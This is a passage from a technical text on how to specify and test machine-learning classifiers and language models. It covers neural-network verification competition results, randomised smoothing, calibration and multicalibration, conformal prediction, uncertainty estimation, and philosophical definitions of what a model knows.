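A verifier returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown", or it runs out of time. The last two outcomes do not show whether the requirement holds, so they widen the range of possible values for the worst recall. Suppose the verifier proves 165 of the 190 detections robust, finds counterexamples for 12, and leaves 13 undecided. The worst recall is then at least 165/200 = 0.825 and at most 178/200 = 0.89. The tester can conclude that recall stays above 0.8 under this noise and that it does not always stay above 0.9, but she cannot tell whether it always stays above 0.85.

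Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran into this problem with networks he had trained to be robust. For each network, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows his results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the range they leave for the worst-case accuracy.

| Network | ε | Accuracy without noise | Proved robust | Timed out | Worst-case accuracy |
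|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| normal width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% to 35.9% |

At 2/255, the normal network has more images proved robust, but the wide one may still be more robust because their ranges overlap. Ranking networks by "certified accuracy", the share of images proved robust, therefore partly measures how easy they are to verify. The timeouts on all six of Kaulen's networks, two of which used a different image dataset, add up to about 35 days of computing.

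The competition's scoring discourages guesses. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so a tool should answer only if it has at least a 93.75% chance of being right. One entry, SobolBox, still risked wrong answers. It samples a network's outputs and may return "holds" if it finds no violation near the extremes, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". This worked on all 60 problems in one benchmark, but two wrong answers in another reduced its score there to zero.

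### How large a network can be

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 round had 24 benchmarks, and the table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of them.

| Benchmark | Numbers in the input | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unresolved |
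|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| vision transformers (images) | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Kaulen's robust networks (images) | (not listed) | (not listed) | 27 | 11 | 22 |
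| traffic signs (images) | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16 (images) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let the noise change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their problems went unsolved, because their attention layers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU units. The traffic sign result is the least encouraging for a carmaker, since no tool proved robustness for any photograph.

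These solve rates are not estimates of how many ordinary photographs a verifier can handle, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a basic bound could already verify, and Kaulen deliberately included some images on which α,β-CROWN had timed out.

Verifiers have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, wrote it in two months. The organisers can easily catch a false "violated" by running the network on the counterexample that the tool must supply, but they discover a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT received full marks for returning "holds" on all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN did so on only 123. But the benchmark's proposers had removed most images with counterexamples, and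 they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so it seems too early to count all 200 as proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different chips and software may round differently. A photograph near a decision boundary could therefore get one label on the tester's computer and another in the car. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. This makes their verdicts reproducible, but they acknowledge that it does not settle borderline cases for other implementations. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

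### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the search through a network's units by changing the classifier. To label a photograph v, it makes many copies of v, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs the original detector on each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability of that answer on a noisy copy. If p is above 0.5, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image closer to v than the L² distance

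r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

In the worst case, the original detector's output changes at a flat boundary. If it labels 90% of the noisy copies of v "pedestrian", that boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from v. An attacker who moves v by 0.64 straight towards the boundary puts it on the boundary, where only half the noisy copies are labelled "pedestrian". With any other detector that has the same p, the attacker must move v at least as far to remove the majority for "pedestrian". This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful hypothesis test.

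The formula requires only p, so it applies to networks of any size. The tester cannot calculate p exactly, so she has to estimate it from a sample. If the network answers "pedestrian" for 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, her 95% lower bound on p is 0.883 and the radius she can certify is about 0.595. To keep the chance of any false certificate among 200 photographs below 5%, she has to divide 0.05 by 200, which reduces the radius to about 0.55. She should also choose the answer from one batch of copies and estimate p from another, because using the same batch for both would bias the estimate upwards.

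The certificate is therefore a statistical belief, which may be wrong if the sample was unlucky. The test's assumptions are unusually safe here because the tester generates the noise herself, rather than relying on someone else's account of how they collected photographs.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the car must run that instead of the original detector, which could mean a thousand runs of the network for every photograph. Those runs only estimate the most common answer, so the car may occasionally return a different one. The radius is also small, since an L² distance of 0.64 spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a VGGNet-16 image changes each of them by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

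### Do the proofs cover the right photographs?

Even with a perfect verifier, the tester would still have two questions about the world. One is whether her photographs represent the population. The sampling bounds for ordinary recall apply if she counts each proof as a pass and every other result, including "unknown", as a failure. If she has proofs for 165 of 200 pedestrian photographs drawn independently from the population, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the detector is robust on at least 77% of the pedestrian photographs in that population.

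ε may also fail to describe the disturbances that matter. When ε is 1/255, we can safely assume that H's label stays the same, because people cannot see a one-step change in each pixel value. But frost on the lens changes a photograph far more, and people still recognise the pedestrian. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set the limit by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in images altered by one of eight transformations, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, and estimated how much change people tolerate before their performance suffers.

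To compare such different changes, they define a visual change Δ_v from two existing measures of image quality. One, VSNR, detects whether people can see the change at all. The other, VIF, is 1 if an altered image is as good as the original and lower if it is worse. Δ_v is 0 when the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF otherwise. For frost, the experiments gave two requirements:

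- A classifier's accuracy must not fall as long as Δ_v is at most 0.84.
- The share of its labels that stay the same must not fall as long as Δ_v is at most 0.91.

The second requirement doesn't need correct labels, so a tester can check it on unlabelled photographs. Hu and colleagues applied their method to 13 image classifiers and report that it found reliability gaps that existing methods could not detect.

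These requirements are more relevant to driving than a limit of 1/255, but they are weaker because they concern average performance over randomly chosen amounts of frost, whereas K_ε covers the worst case. A classifier could fail badly at one particular amount and still meet them. They are also relative to the classifier's own performance without frost, so a classifier that is right half the time in both conditions passes. The formal requirement on accuracy, "at least as high as before", has no tolerance. If frost makes no difference to a classifier, its accuracy lies exactly on the limit, so data cannot confirm the requirement, just as they cannot confirm exact fairness. Allowing a drop of 0.02, for example, would solve this.

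Some VNN-COMP benchmarks combine realistic changes with worst-case proofs. They put a second network in front of the classifier to turn a few numbers into an image, and the verifier searches over those numbers instead of pixels. In one benchmark the generating network slants handwritten digits, and six tools solved all 72 problems. The proofs cover only the images the generating network can produce, so someone still has to show that these include real disturbances. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, derives its pixel limits from movements of a camera in a room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

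The safeNLP benchmark represents each sentence by 30 numbers and requires the classifier to give the same label throughout a box that contains several paraphrases. Verifiers found counterexamples in 662 of its 1,080 boxes. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, though, and may not correspond to any sentence.

### Languages for writing the problems down

Verifiers read problems in a common format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes the conditions for a counterexample. For the pedestrian detector, it would list the lower and upper limits of each pixel value and the condition f_none ≥ f_ped. The reference labeller H affects the file only by determining which score must be higher.

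Version 1.0 of the format had no precise syntax, and each tool interpreted it slightly differently. It also could not express some common requirements, and developers got round this by building part of the specification into the network. In one benchmark, the limits on a controller's output depended on its input, so the proposers added connections that copied the input to the output. The proposers of another built the sines and cosines of a power grid's equations into the network.

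*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the VNN-LIB format a formal syntax, a type system and a semantics. Version 1.0 relied on a separate file format for the network, whose meaning was informal and kept changing. Version 2.0 states only the minimum it needs from a network format, so the meaning of a specification no longer depends on a particular release of that format. All benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version.

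The new version can also refer to several networks, or to the same network several times. Requirements that compare outputs need this, such as the rule that a loan applicant with a higher income must not do worse. A tester can now ask directly for inputs x₁ ≤ x₂ with f(x₁) > f(x₂). In a new benchmark on monotonicity for the collision-avoidance networks, four tools found counterexamples in all 50 problems.

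A requirement on recall still cannot be stated in a single VNN-LIB file, because each file covers particular inputs and recall is a proportion of a dataset. The tester has to write one file for each pedestrian photograph, count the proofs with a separate program, and use a statistical test to draw a conclusion about the population. StatEL can state the whole requirement in one line, but no tool in the competition accepts StatEL.

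## Classifiers that report whether they know

A verifier or a statistical test supports a claim about many photographs at once. But a car acts on one photograph at a time, and a recall of 0.95 does not show whether the detector is wrong about that photograph. It would help if the detector returned a measure of its own reliability with each label. That measure needs a specification too, because it can also be wrong.

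### Justification from neighbouring examples

In *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) base their specification on a classical theory from epistemology, under which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. They treat a network's label as its belief and look for the justification in the training data. They call the resulting system an epistemic classifier.

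The system starts from a finished network g and a few of its layers. Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, so one can measure how far apart two inputs are in that layer. The developers run the training set through the network once and store these numbers in a search tree. For a new input x, the system then works as follows:

1. It computes the network's label, g(x).
2. In each chosen layer i, it finds every training example within a distance εᵢ of x. The correct labels of these neighbours form the support Sᵢ(x).
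3. If any support is empty, the justification J(x) is empty. Otherwise J(x) is the union of the supports.
4. It returns g(x) with "I know" if J(x) contains g(x) and nothing else, with "I may know" if J(x) contains g(x) and other labels, and with "I don't know" if J(x) does not contain g(x).

Suppose the pedestrian detector labels a photograph "pedestrian". In an early layer, all 6 of the photograph's neighbours show pedestrians. In a late layer, 39 of 40 do, and one shows a postbox. The union contains both labels, so the system returns "I may know". It would return the same if 20 of the 40 showed postboxes, because the support records which labels occur but not how often. Similarly, the system returns "I don't know" both when the photograph has no neighbours and when it has many but none has the label the network predicted.

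Every answer is "I don't know" if ε is tiny, because no input has neighbours, and "I may know" if ε is huge, because every input has neighbours of every kind. Virani and colleagues choose the ε that gives the most "I know" answers on held-out data. They also recommend combining an early layer with a late one. An adversarial example may already lie among examples of the wrong class in the late layers, while distances between images in the input space match human judgement poorly and the search there is slow.

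They tested the method on six datasets and compared it with a simple threshold, which returns "I know" when the network's highest output probability is large enough. The table gives results for four of the datasets.

| Test data | Threshold: "I know" | Correct when "I know" | Neighbours: "I know" | Correct when "I know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 62.2% | 99.8% | 59.0% | 99.7% |
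| the same, attacked | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.0% | (none) |
| traffic signs | 46.6% | 100.0% | 48.8% | 99.9% |
| the same, attacked | 63.1% | 6.4% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| synthetic time series | 90.7% | 99.6% | 89.7% | 100.0% |
| the same, attacked | 24.3% | 56.2% | 34.3% | 94.2% |
| power-grid stability | 66.1% | 99.5% | 61.5% | 99.2% |
| the same, with large noise | 93.3% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 75.0% |

On clean data, the neighbours give no improvement over the threshold alone. Under attack they help a great deal, mostly because the system returns "I know" less often. But it still returned "I know" for 14% of the attacked traffic signs, and nearly all of those labels were wrong. It also withheld "I know" from about half of the clean traffic signs, although the network had labelled 95% of them correctly.

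The networks were small. Virani and colleagues note that the method is hard to scale up because the system must store and search the whole training set, and because most inputs in high-dimensional spaces have few close neighbours.

### Justified, true and lucky

The system cannot check whether its label is true, so "I know" reports only a justified belief. Checking the truth is the tester's job, and StatEL can express the requirement:

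P_≥0.5 know ∧ (know ⊃ P_≥0.99 correct).

Without the first half, the developers could meet the second with a system that almost never returns "I know". To support the second half at the 5% level, the tester needs at least 299 "I know" answers, all correct. The results on irises, another of the six datasets, are much weaker evidence than they look. They appear to come from 45 test flowers, with 40 "I know" answers, all correct. That gives a lower bound of 0.93 on the probability that an "I know" answer is correct, and the network also classified the other 5 flowers correctly.

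Even if an epistemic classifier scored perfectly, its justified, correct labels might not all amount to knowledge. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described beliefs that are justified but true only by luck, and most philosophers agree that these are not knowledge. A classifier's labels can have the same flaw. Suppose all the training photographs of a certain bus shelter were taken at rush hour and show people waiting. A new photograph shows the shelter empty except for a poster of a woman, with a man just visible behind a van at the edge of the picture. H sees the man and labels the photograph "pedestrian". The network responds to the poster and returns the same label, and the neighbours all have that label too. The label is true and justified, but the network would have returned it even without the man. A tester could discover this by editing him out of the photograph, but not by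 counting correct answers.

The system can also return "I know" because neighbouring training examples happen to share a label. Suppose a blurred shape is a pedestrian half the time, and three training examples of it lie within range. All three will have the same label in a quarter of cases. A network that has fitted its training data will usually repeat that label, so the system returns "I know" even though the label is right only half the time. Ten neighbours would all share a label in only one case in 512, but the definition sets no minimum, so a single neighbour is enough.

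### What a stated 80% must mean

Many classifiers return a probability instead of a verdict. Calibration, one of Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions on scores, specifies what the number must mean: of all the photographs to which the detector gives 0.8, 80% must show a pedestrian. Suppose a version of the detector gives these results on 1,000 photographs:

| Stated probability | Photographs | Pedestrians | Observed share |
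|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 700 | 14 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 96 | 0.96 |

Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the sum of the gaps between the stated and observed shares in each row, weighted by the row's share of the photographs. Here it is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.013, which is very low even though the 80% is off by ten points. A requirement for each stated value, such as says_0.8 ⊃ P_[0.75, 0.85] ped, would expose the error.

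A model that returns 0.2 for every photograph has an ECE of 0, because 200 of the 1,000 photographs show a pedestrian. It beats the detector on this measure even though it ignores the photograph. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how a lender could exploit this by giving every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated, but the lender would deny credit to members who would repay. A requirement on calibration therefore needs to be paired with one on accuracy. The average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0) is 0.056 for the detector and 0.16 for the constant model.

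A tester can check calibration with ordinary labelled data, but each stated probability needs its own sample. If a classifier gives 0.8 to 100 photographs and 70 of them contain pedestrians, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is 0.60 to 0.79, which only just excludes 0.8. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the rate to within 0.05 requires 738 photographs that receive 0.8, or about 7,400 in total if one in ten receives that value. As with fairness, data can confirm calibration only to within a stated tolerance.

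If the detector can return any number between 0 and 1, hardly any value occurs twice, so the tester has to group nearby values. Grouping can hide errors. If 90% of the photographs given a probability of 0.7 show pedestrians, and 70% of an equal number given 0.9 do, the combined group looks perfectly calibrated at 0.8.

### Calibration on many groups at once

Suppose the developers correct the detector so that it returns 0.7 for those 100 photographs. Thirty of them show snowy roads, and 12 of these contain a pedestrian. Of the other 70, 58 contain one. The 0.7 is right on average, but the share of photographs with a pedestrian is 0.40 in snow and 0.83 elsewhere.

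Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration to rule this out. Given a list of groups, which may overlap, a model is α-multicalibrated if, within every group, the share of photographs showing pedestrians among those assigned probability v is within α of v. (The full definition exempts a small fraction of each group.) The constant model fails if any group's share of pedestrians differs by more than α from the probability the model states. The groups need not correspond to sensitive attributes. The list could contain every group defined by a combination of four recorded features, as long as each group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population. Including every possible group would require the right probability for every individual, which no small sample can provide.

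Their training method repeatedly looks for a group and a stated value where the average outcome is too far from that value, and shifts those predictions to correct it. Each shift reduces the squared error, so the process must end. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use techniques from adaptive data analysis so that the method can safely reuse the same data. Multicalibration sacrifices little accuracy. For any collection of models the developers choose, some multicalibrated model has a squared error at most 6α above that of the best model in the collection. Training can take a lot of computing time, because under standard cryptographic assumptions the time must grow with some power of the number of groups.

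They chose to strengthen calibration instead of requiring equal error rates, and defend this with an example of rain forecasts for two cities over ten days. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in the other, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts could hardly be better, yet the forecaster gave the sunny days in the rainy city a much higher probability of rain than those in the dry one. The argument is persuasive if nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones beforehand, but less so if the forecaster could have and did not try.

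*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how much data it takes to learn such a model. Up to logarithmic factors, reaching an ECE of ε requires 1/ε² examples for plain calibration and 1/ε³ for multicalibration when the number of groups may grow with 1/ε. Halving ε therefore takes four times as much data for plain calibration and eight times as much for multicalibration. The original multicalibration algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷ examples by the same measure. This measure weights each group's error by the group's size. If a group makes up 1% of the population and every probability in it is wrong by 0.5, it contributes only 0.005, so the unweighted definition is better when small groups matter.

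Checking a finished model against a fixed list is easier than learning a model. With 1,000 groups and ten stated values, there are 10,000 shares to estimate, and correcting for multiple tests raises the number of photographs that Hoeffding's inequality requires for each share from 738 to 2,580. If a combination of group and value occurs in only 0.1% of photographs, finding 2,580 examples means collecting about 2.6 million photographs.

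### Prediction sets with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a probability. A set with one label is a definite answer, and a set with several signals that the model cannot tell them apart. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the simplest version, split conformal prediction, for numerical predictions. For labels, it works like this:

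1. The developers train the model on part of the data and keep the rest as a calibration set of n examples.
2. For each calibration example, they compute a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
3. They choose an error rate α. The cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, the system returns every label whose score is at most the cutoff.

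With 99 calibration photographs and an error rate of 10%, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives "pedestrian" 0.90, "cyclist" 0.06 and "neither" 0.04, the set contains only "pedestrian". If the probabilities are instead 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

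The set contains the correct label with at least 90% probability. Adding the score of the new photograph's correct label to the 99 others gives 100 scores. If all 100 photographs come from the same population, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the correct label only if the new score exceeds the 90th smallest of the others, which requires a rank from 91 to 100. This argument holds even for a poor model, though a poor model produces larger sets. If there are fewer than nine calibration examples, k is larger than n and the system has to return every label.

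A tester therefore has little to measure. She can recompute the cutoff from the 99 scores and ask, as with any statistical test, whether the calibration photographs resemble those the car will take. But the 90% is partly an average over the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With 99 examples, the finished system's true coverage falls below 85% about 6% of the time. To test the finished system on fresh photographs, she should choose a claim slightly below the target. If the true coverage is 90%, she needs about 1,550 photographs for an 80% chance of confirming that it is above 88%.

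### Why the guarantee cannot hold for every input

The 90% guarantee is also an average over inputs. If 10% of photographs show snow, a system could miss the correct label in every snowy photograph, include it in all the others, and still meet the guarantee. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients but for none of those under 25.

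Each patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues restate a proof, which they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the population. If a method guarantees coverage at every input, whatever the population, its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every input whose own probability is zero. The calibration data almost surely do not contain that exact input, so they cannot rule out that outcomes there differ abruptly from those nearby. For labels, the same reasoning means that the set must include each possible label at least 90% of the time. A system can do this without using the photograph, by returning every label nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still describes this impossibility as a fundamental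 limit.

A weaker requirement is coverage in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. Lowering the overall error rate to αδ achieves this, because even if all the errors fall in one such group, its error rate is at most α. With α = δ = 0.1, the overall coverage must be 99%, and the cutoff becomes the largest of the 99 scores. With δ = 0.05, the system has to return every label. Barber and colleagues prove that for numerical predictions, no method does substantially better than this crude solution.

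As with multicalibration, the way out is to list the groups in advance. If the developers collect 99 calibration photographs of snowy roads and compute a separate cutoff for them, the guarantee holds for snow. If groups overlap, the system can use the largest cutoff of any group that contains the input. The list can be long but not too rich for the data. One natural choice is every sufficiently large group of inputs that lie within some distance of a given one. For inputs of 3,072 numbers, such as small colour photographs, Barber and colleagues' theorem shows that with 1,535 examples or fewer, the guarantee for these groups again costs as much as the crude solution. (This result uses a slightly stronger form of the guarantee.)

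### Chance and lack of data

A stated probability of 0.5 can reflect chance, called aleatoric uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone may consider both answers equally likely in each case, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, whereas nothing settles the toss in advance. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Calibration cannot distinguish the two kinds, since a model may meet the requirement for 0.5 in either case.

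The boundary between epistemic uncertainty and uncertainty from chance depends on what the model can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. Similarly, whether a dark shape in a night photograph is a pedestrian may be a matter of chance until the developers add an infrared camera. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) therefore calls the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. In Kawamoto's model, H always gives the same image the same label, so all of a detector's uncertainty about that label is epistemic.

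A common way to estimate both kinds is to train several networks and compare their answers. As *JUCAL* (2026) explains, the uncertainty within each network estimates chance, and the disagreement between networks estimates lack of knowledge. If every network returns 0.5, the estimate is all chance. If half return 0.05 and half 0.95, the average is also 0.5. The total entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but in the second, 0.71 bits come from disagreement. The method fails when all the networks share a limitation. For example, if they are too simple for the task, they may agree, and their common error is then included in the estimate for chance.

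*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance and recommends sets of distributions or probability intervals instead. A detector could then return an interval of 0.1 to 0.9 for a kind of photograph that was absent from its training data.

### Whether current methods measure the lack of data

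An ordinary test dataset has only one label for each photograph, so it cannot show whether a detector is uncertain because the photographs are ambiguous or because it has not learned to classify them. Suppose a detector returns 0.5 for 1,000 photographs and 500 of them have the label "pedestrian". The photographs may be so blurred that people disagree about each one, or they may be clear to people but hard for the detector to classify. The labels look the same in both cases. If two people label each photograph independently, the tester can tell the cases apart, because their labels will agree about half the time if the photographs are blurred and always if they are clear.

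For squared error, two labels per photograph are enough to estimate the average epistemic part. If p is the share of people who would say "pedestrian" and q is the stated probability, the epistemic part is (p − q)². For two independent labels y₁ and y₂, each 1 or 0, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) averages exactly (p − q)². By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,150 photographs with two labels each give the average epistemic part to within 0.05. Checking a detector's estimate for a single photograph takes many more labels of that photograph, because 50 labels determine p only to within about 0.14.

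*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen methods by how well each identifies the inputs with the most regret, which is the model's expected error minus that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. It uses datasets with repeated labels, including one with about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Researchers usually test such methods on other tasks, such as detecting inputs from a different source. On the dataset with about 50 labels per photograph, the methods' ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with their ranking by detection of similar images from a different source, and 0.04 when those images were very different. A method that does well on the usual tests may therefore be poor at identifying inputs with high regret.

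Researchers have also worried that the two estimates mostly measure the same thing. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark that found a rank correlation of at least 0.88 between them on a standard image dataset. Paplhám and colleagues reply that this need not be a failure, since the true quantities had a correlation of 0.87 on their version of that dataset. But separating the estimates still helped little on two datasets where total expected error and regret clearly differed. The best combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than its better single estimate. Larger networks may make the problem worse, since *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that the epistemic estimate can vanish as networks grow.

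Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoided human labels by constructing the truth themselves. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated numerical outcomes from random functions with known noise, so they could calculate how uncertain an ideal observer should be after seeing the training data. For squared error, a model's expected loss at an input has three parts:

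variance of the noise + variance of the plausible functions + (their mean − the model's prediction)².

The epistemic uncertainty is the sum of the last two parts. If the noise has a variance of 4, the plausible functions have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and the model predicts 13, the loss is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. A method that reports only the variance of the functions would give an epistemic uncertainty of 1 instead of 10.

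All 17 methods tested tended to make this mistake, because their estimates followed the variance of the functions more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty. Their rank correlations with the true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for uncertainty due to chance. So current methods measure the lack of data to some extent, but even the best rank inputs by epistemic uncertainty quite imperfectly, and the methods tend to miss the model's own bias. These results are for numerical predictions, and nobody has repeated the benchmark for classifiers.

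Wizgall and colleagues also trained models on white wines and checked whether the epistemic estimates were higher for red ones. Most methods separated red from white almost perfectly, but so did the distance to the ten nearest training examples, which ranked a red wine above a white one 98% of the time. They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The selected red wines still had unusual combinations of features, but the distance to the nearest neighbours ranked them correctly only 57% of the time, and the best of the 17 methods managed 67%. A system that returns "I don't know" when no training example is nearby would probably flag most ordinary red wines, but it would flag the selected ones hardly more often than white wines.

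## Stating and testing what a language model knows

The classifiers discussed so far assign labels from a fixed set, and the reference labeller H uses the same set. A language model, a network that learned to predict the next word of a text, has no such set. If someone asks whether platypuses are mammals, its answer may be "yes", a statement that they belong to the order Monotremata, or three paragraphs about milk and fur. All of these can be correct, so "the model gives x the label ℓ" has no obvious counterpart for a language model.

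Testers usually get round this by grading the replies. Each row of the dataset then holds a question, a reply and one of three grades: correct, wrong or declined. Kawamoto's formulas work on such rows. For example, answered ⊃ P_≥0.9 correct means that when the model answers, it is right at least 90% of the time. But H now has to judge every new reply, whereas one label for each photograph served for every detector. Another language model often does this grading. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked two graders against a blind review of 240 replies to factual questions. A language model agreed with the review on 97.1% of the replies, while a program that searched for listed answers and standard refusal phrases agreed on only 83.8%. If a grader is wrong about 2.9% of replies, a measured rate can be off by up to 2.9 percentage points, however many questions the tester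 asks.

A single fact can also take up many rows of a test set, because a tester can ask about it in many ways. Suppose she asks about 100 facts in ten phrasings each. One model answers every phrasing correctly for 80 facts and none for the other 20. Another answers eight of the ten phrasings correctly for every fact. Both have an accuracy of 0.8. If knowing a fact requires ten correct answers, the first model knows 80 facts and the second knows none. If one correct answer is enough, the second model knows all 100.

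The robustness formulas require a distance between inputs, so they don't determine which standard to use. Inserting "not" adds only one word to a sentence but reverses the right answer, while a paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original.

### One fact under five definitions

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. Under four of them, a model knows a statement p only if p is true and the model believes it, meaning that it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives. They tried the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with p = "platypuses are mammals".

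| Definition, and the philosopher it comes from | What it requires besides true belief | Test | Does Llama-3 know p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | the model believes everything that follows from p and nothing that implies p is false | ask about p and its consequences | no |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | sound reasoning or a source supports the belief | check the model's reasoning, or trace the belief to training text | yes |
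| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | (replaces true belief) p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | no useful one yet | yes, if the bank is whatever it says |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | the model believes p only because it aims at the truth | show that the belief came from a source the model treats as reliable | untested |
| Successful prediction (Austin) | the model is probably right about the relevant consequences of p | ask about a sample of them | yes |

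The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. These two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the first definition. It passes the last definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of almost all mammals.

The contradiction is less clear than it looks, because people also say that mammals don't lay eggs when they mean that mammals generally don't. When the researchers prompted Llama-3 to explain its answer step by step, its output contrasted platypuses with "most other mammals", which allows for exceptions. Asking whether any mammal lays eggs would have been a better test.

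The first definition is also impossible to confirm by asking questions, because infinitely many statements follow from p, though a single wrong answer can refute the claim to knowledge. Austin's version is easier to test because it concerns a rate, for which Fierro and colleagues suggest a threshold such as 95%. To support a claim that the rate is above 0.95 at the 5% level, a tester needs at least 59 consequences, all answered correctly. She also has to draw them at random from the relevant consequences of "platypuses are mammals", a population nobody has defined.

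To test for justification, the researchers checked the model's step-by-step explanation, which correctly cites warm blood, fur and milk. This shows that the model can produce a good argument for p, but not that the argument led it to its answer. It may have retrieved "platypuses are mammals" from memory and composed the reasons afterwards. This problem is more serious for the virtue definition, which concerns the cause of the belief. That definition rules out Gettier's cases, in which a justified belief is true by luck, but a tester can apply it only by finding out what happened inside the model.

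### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

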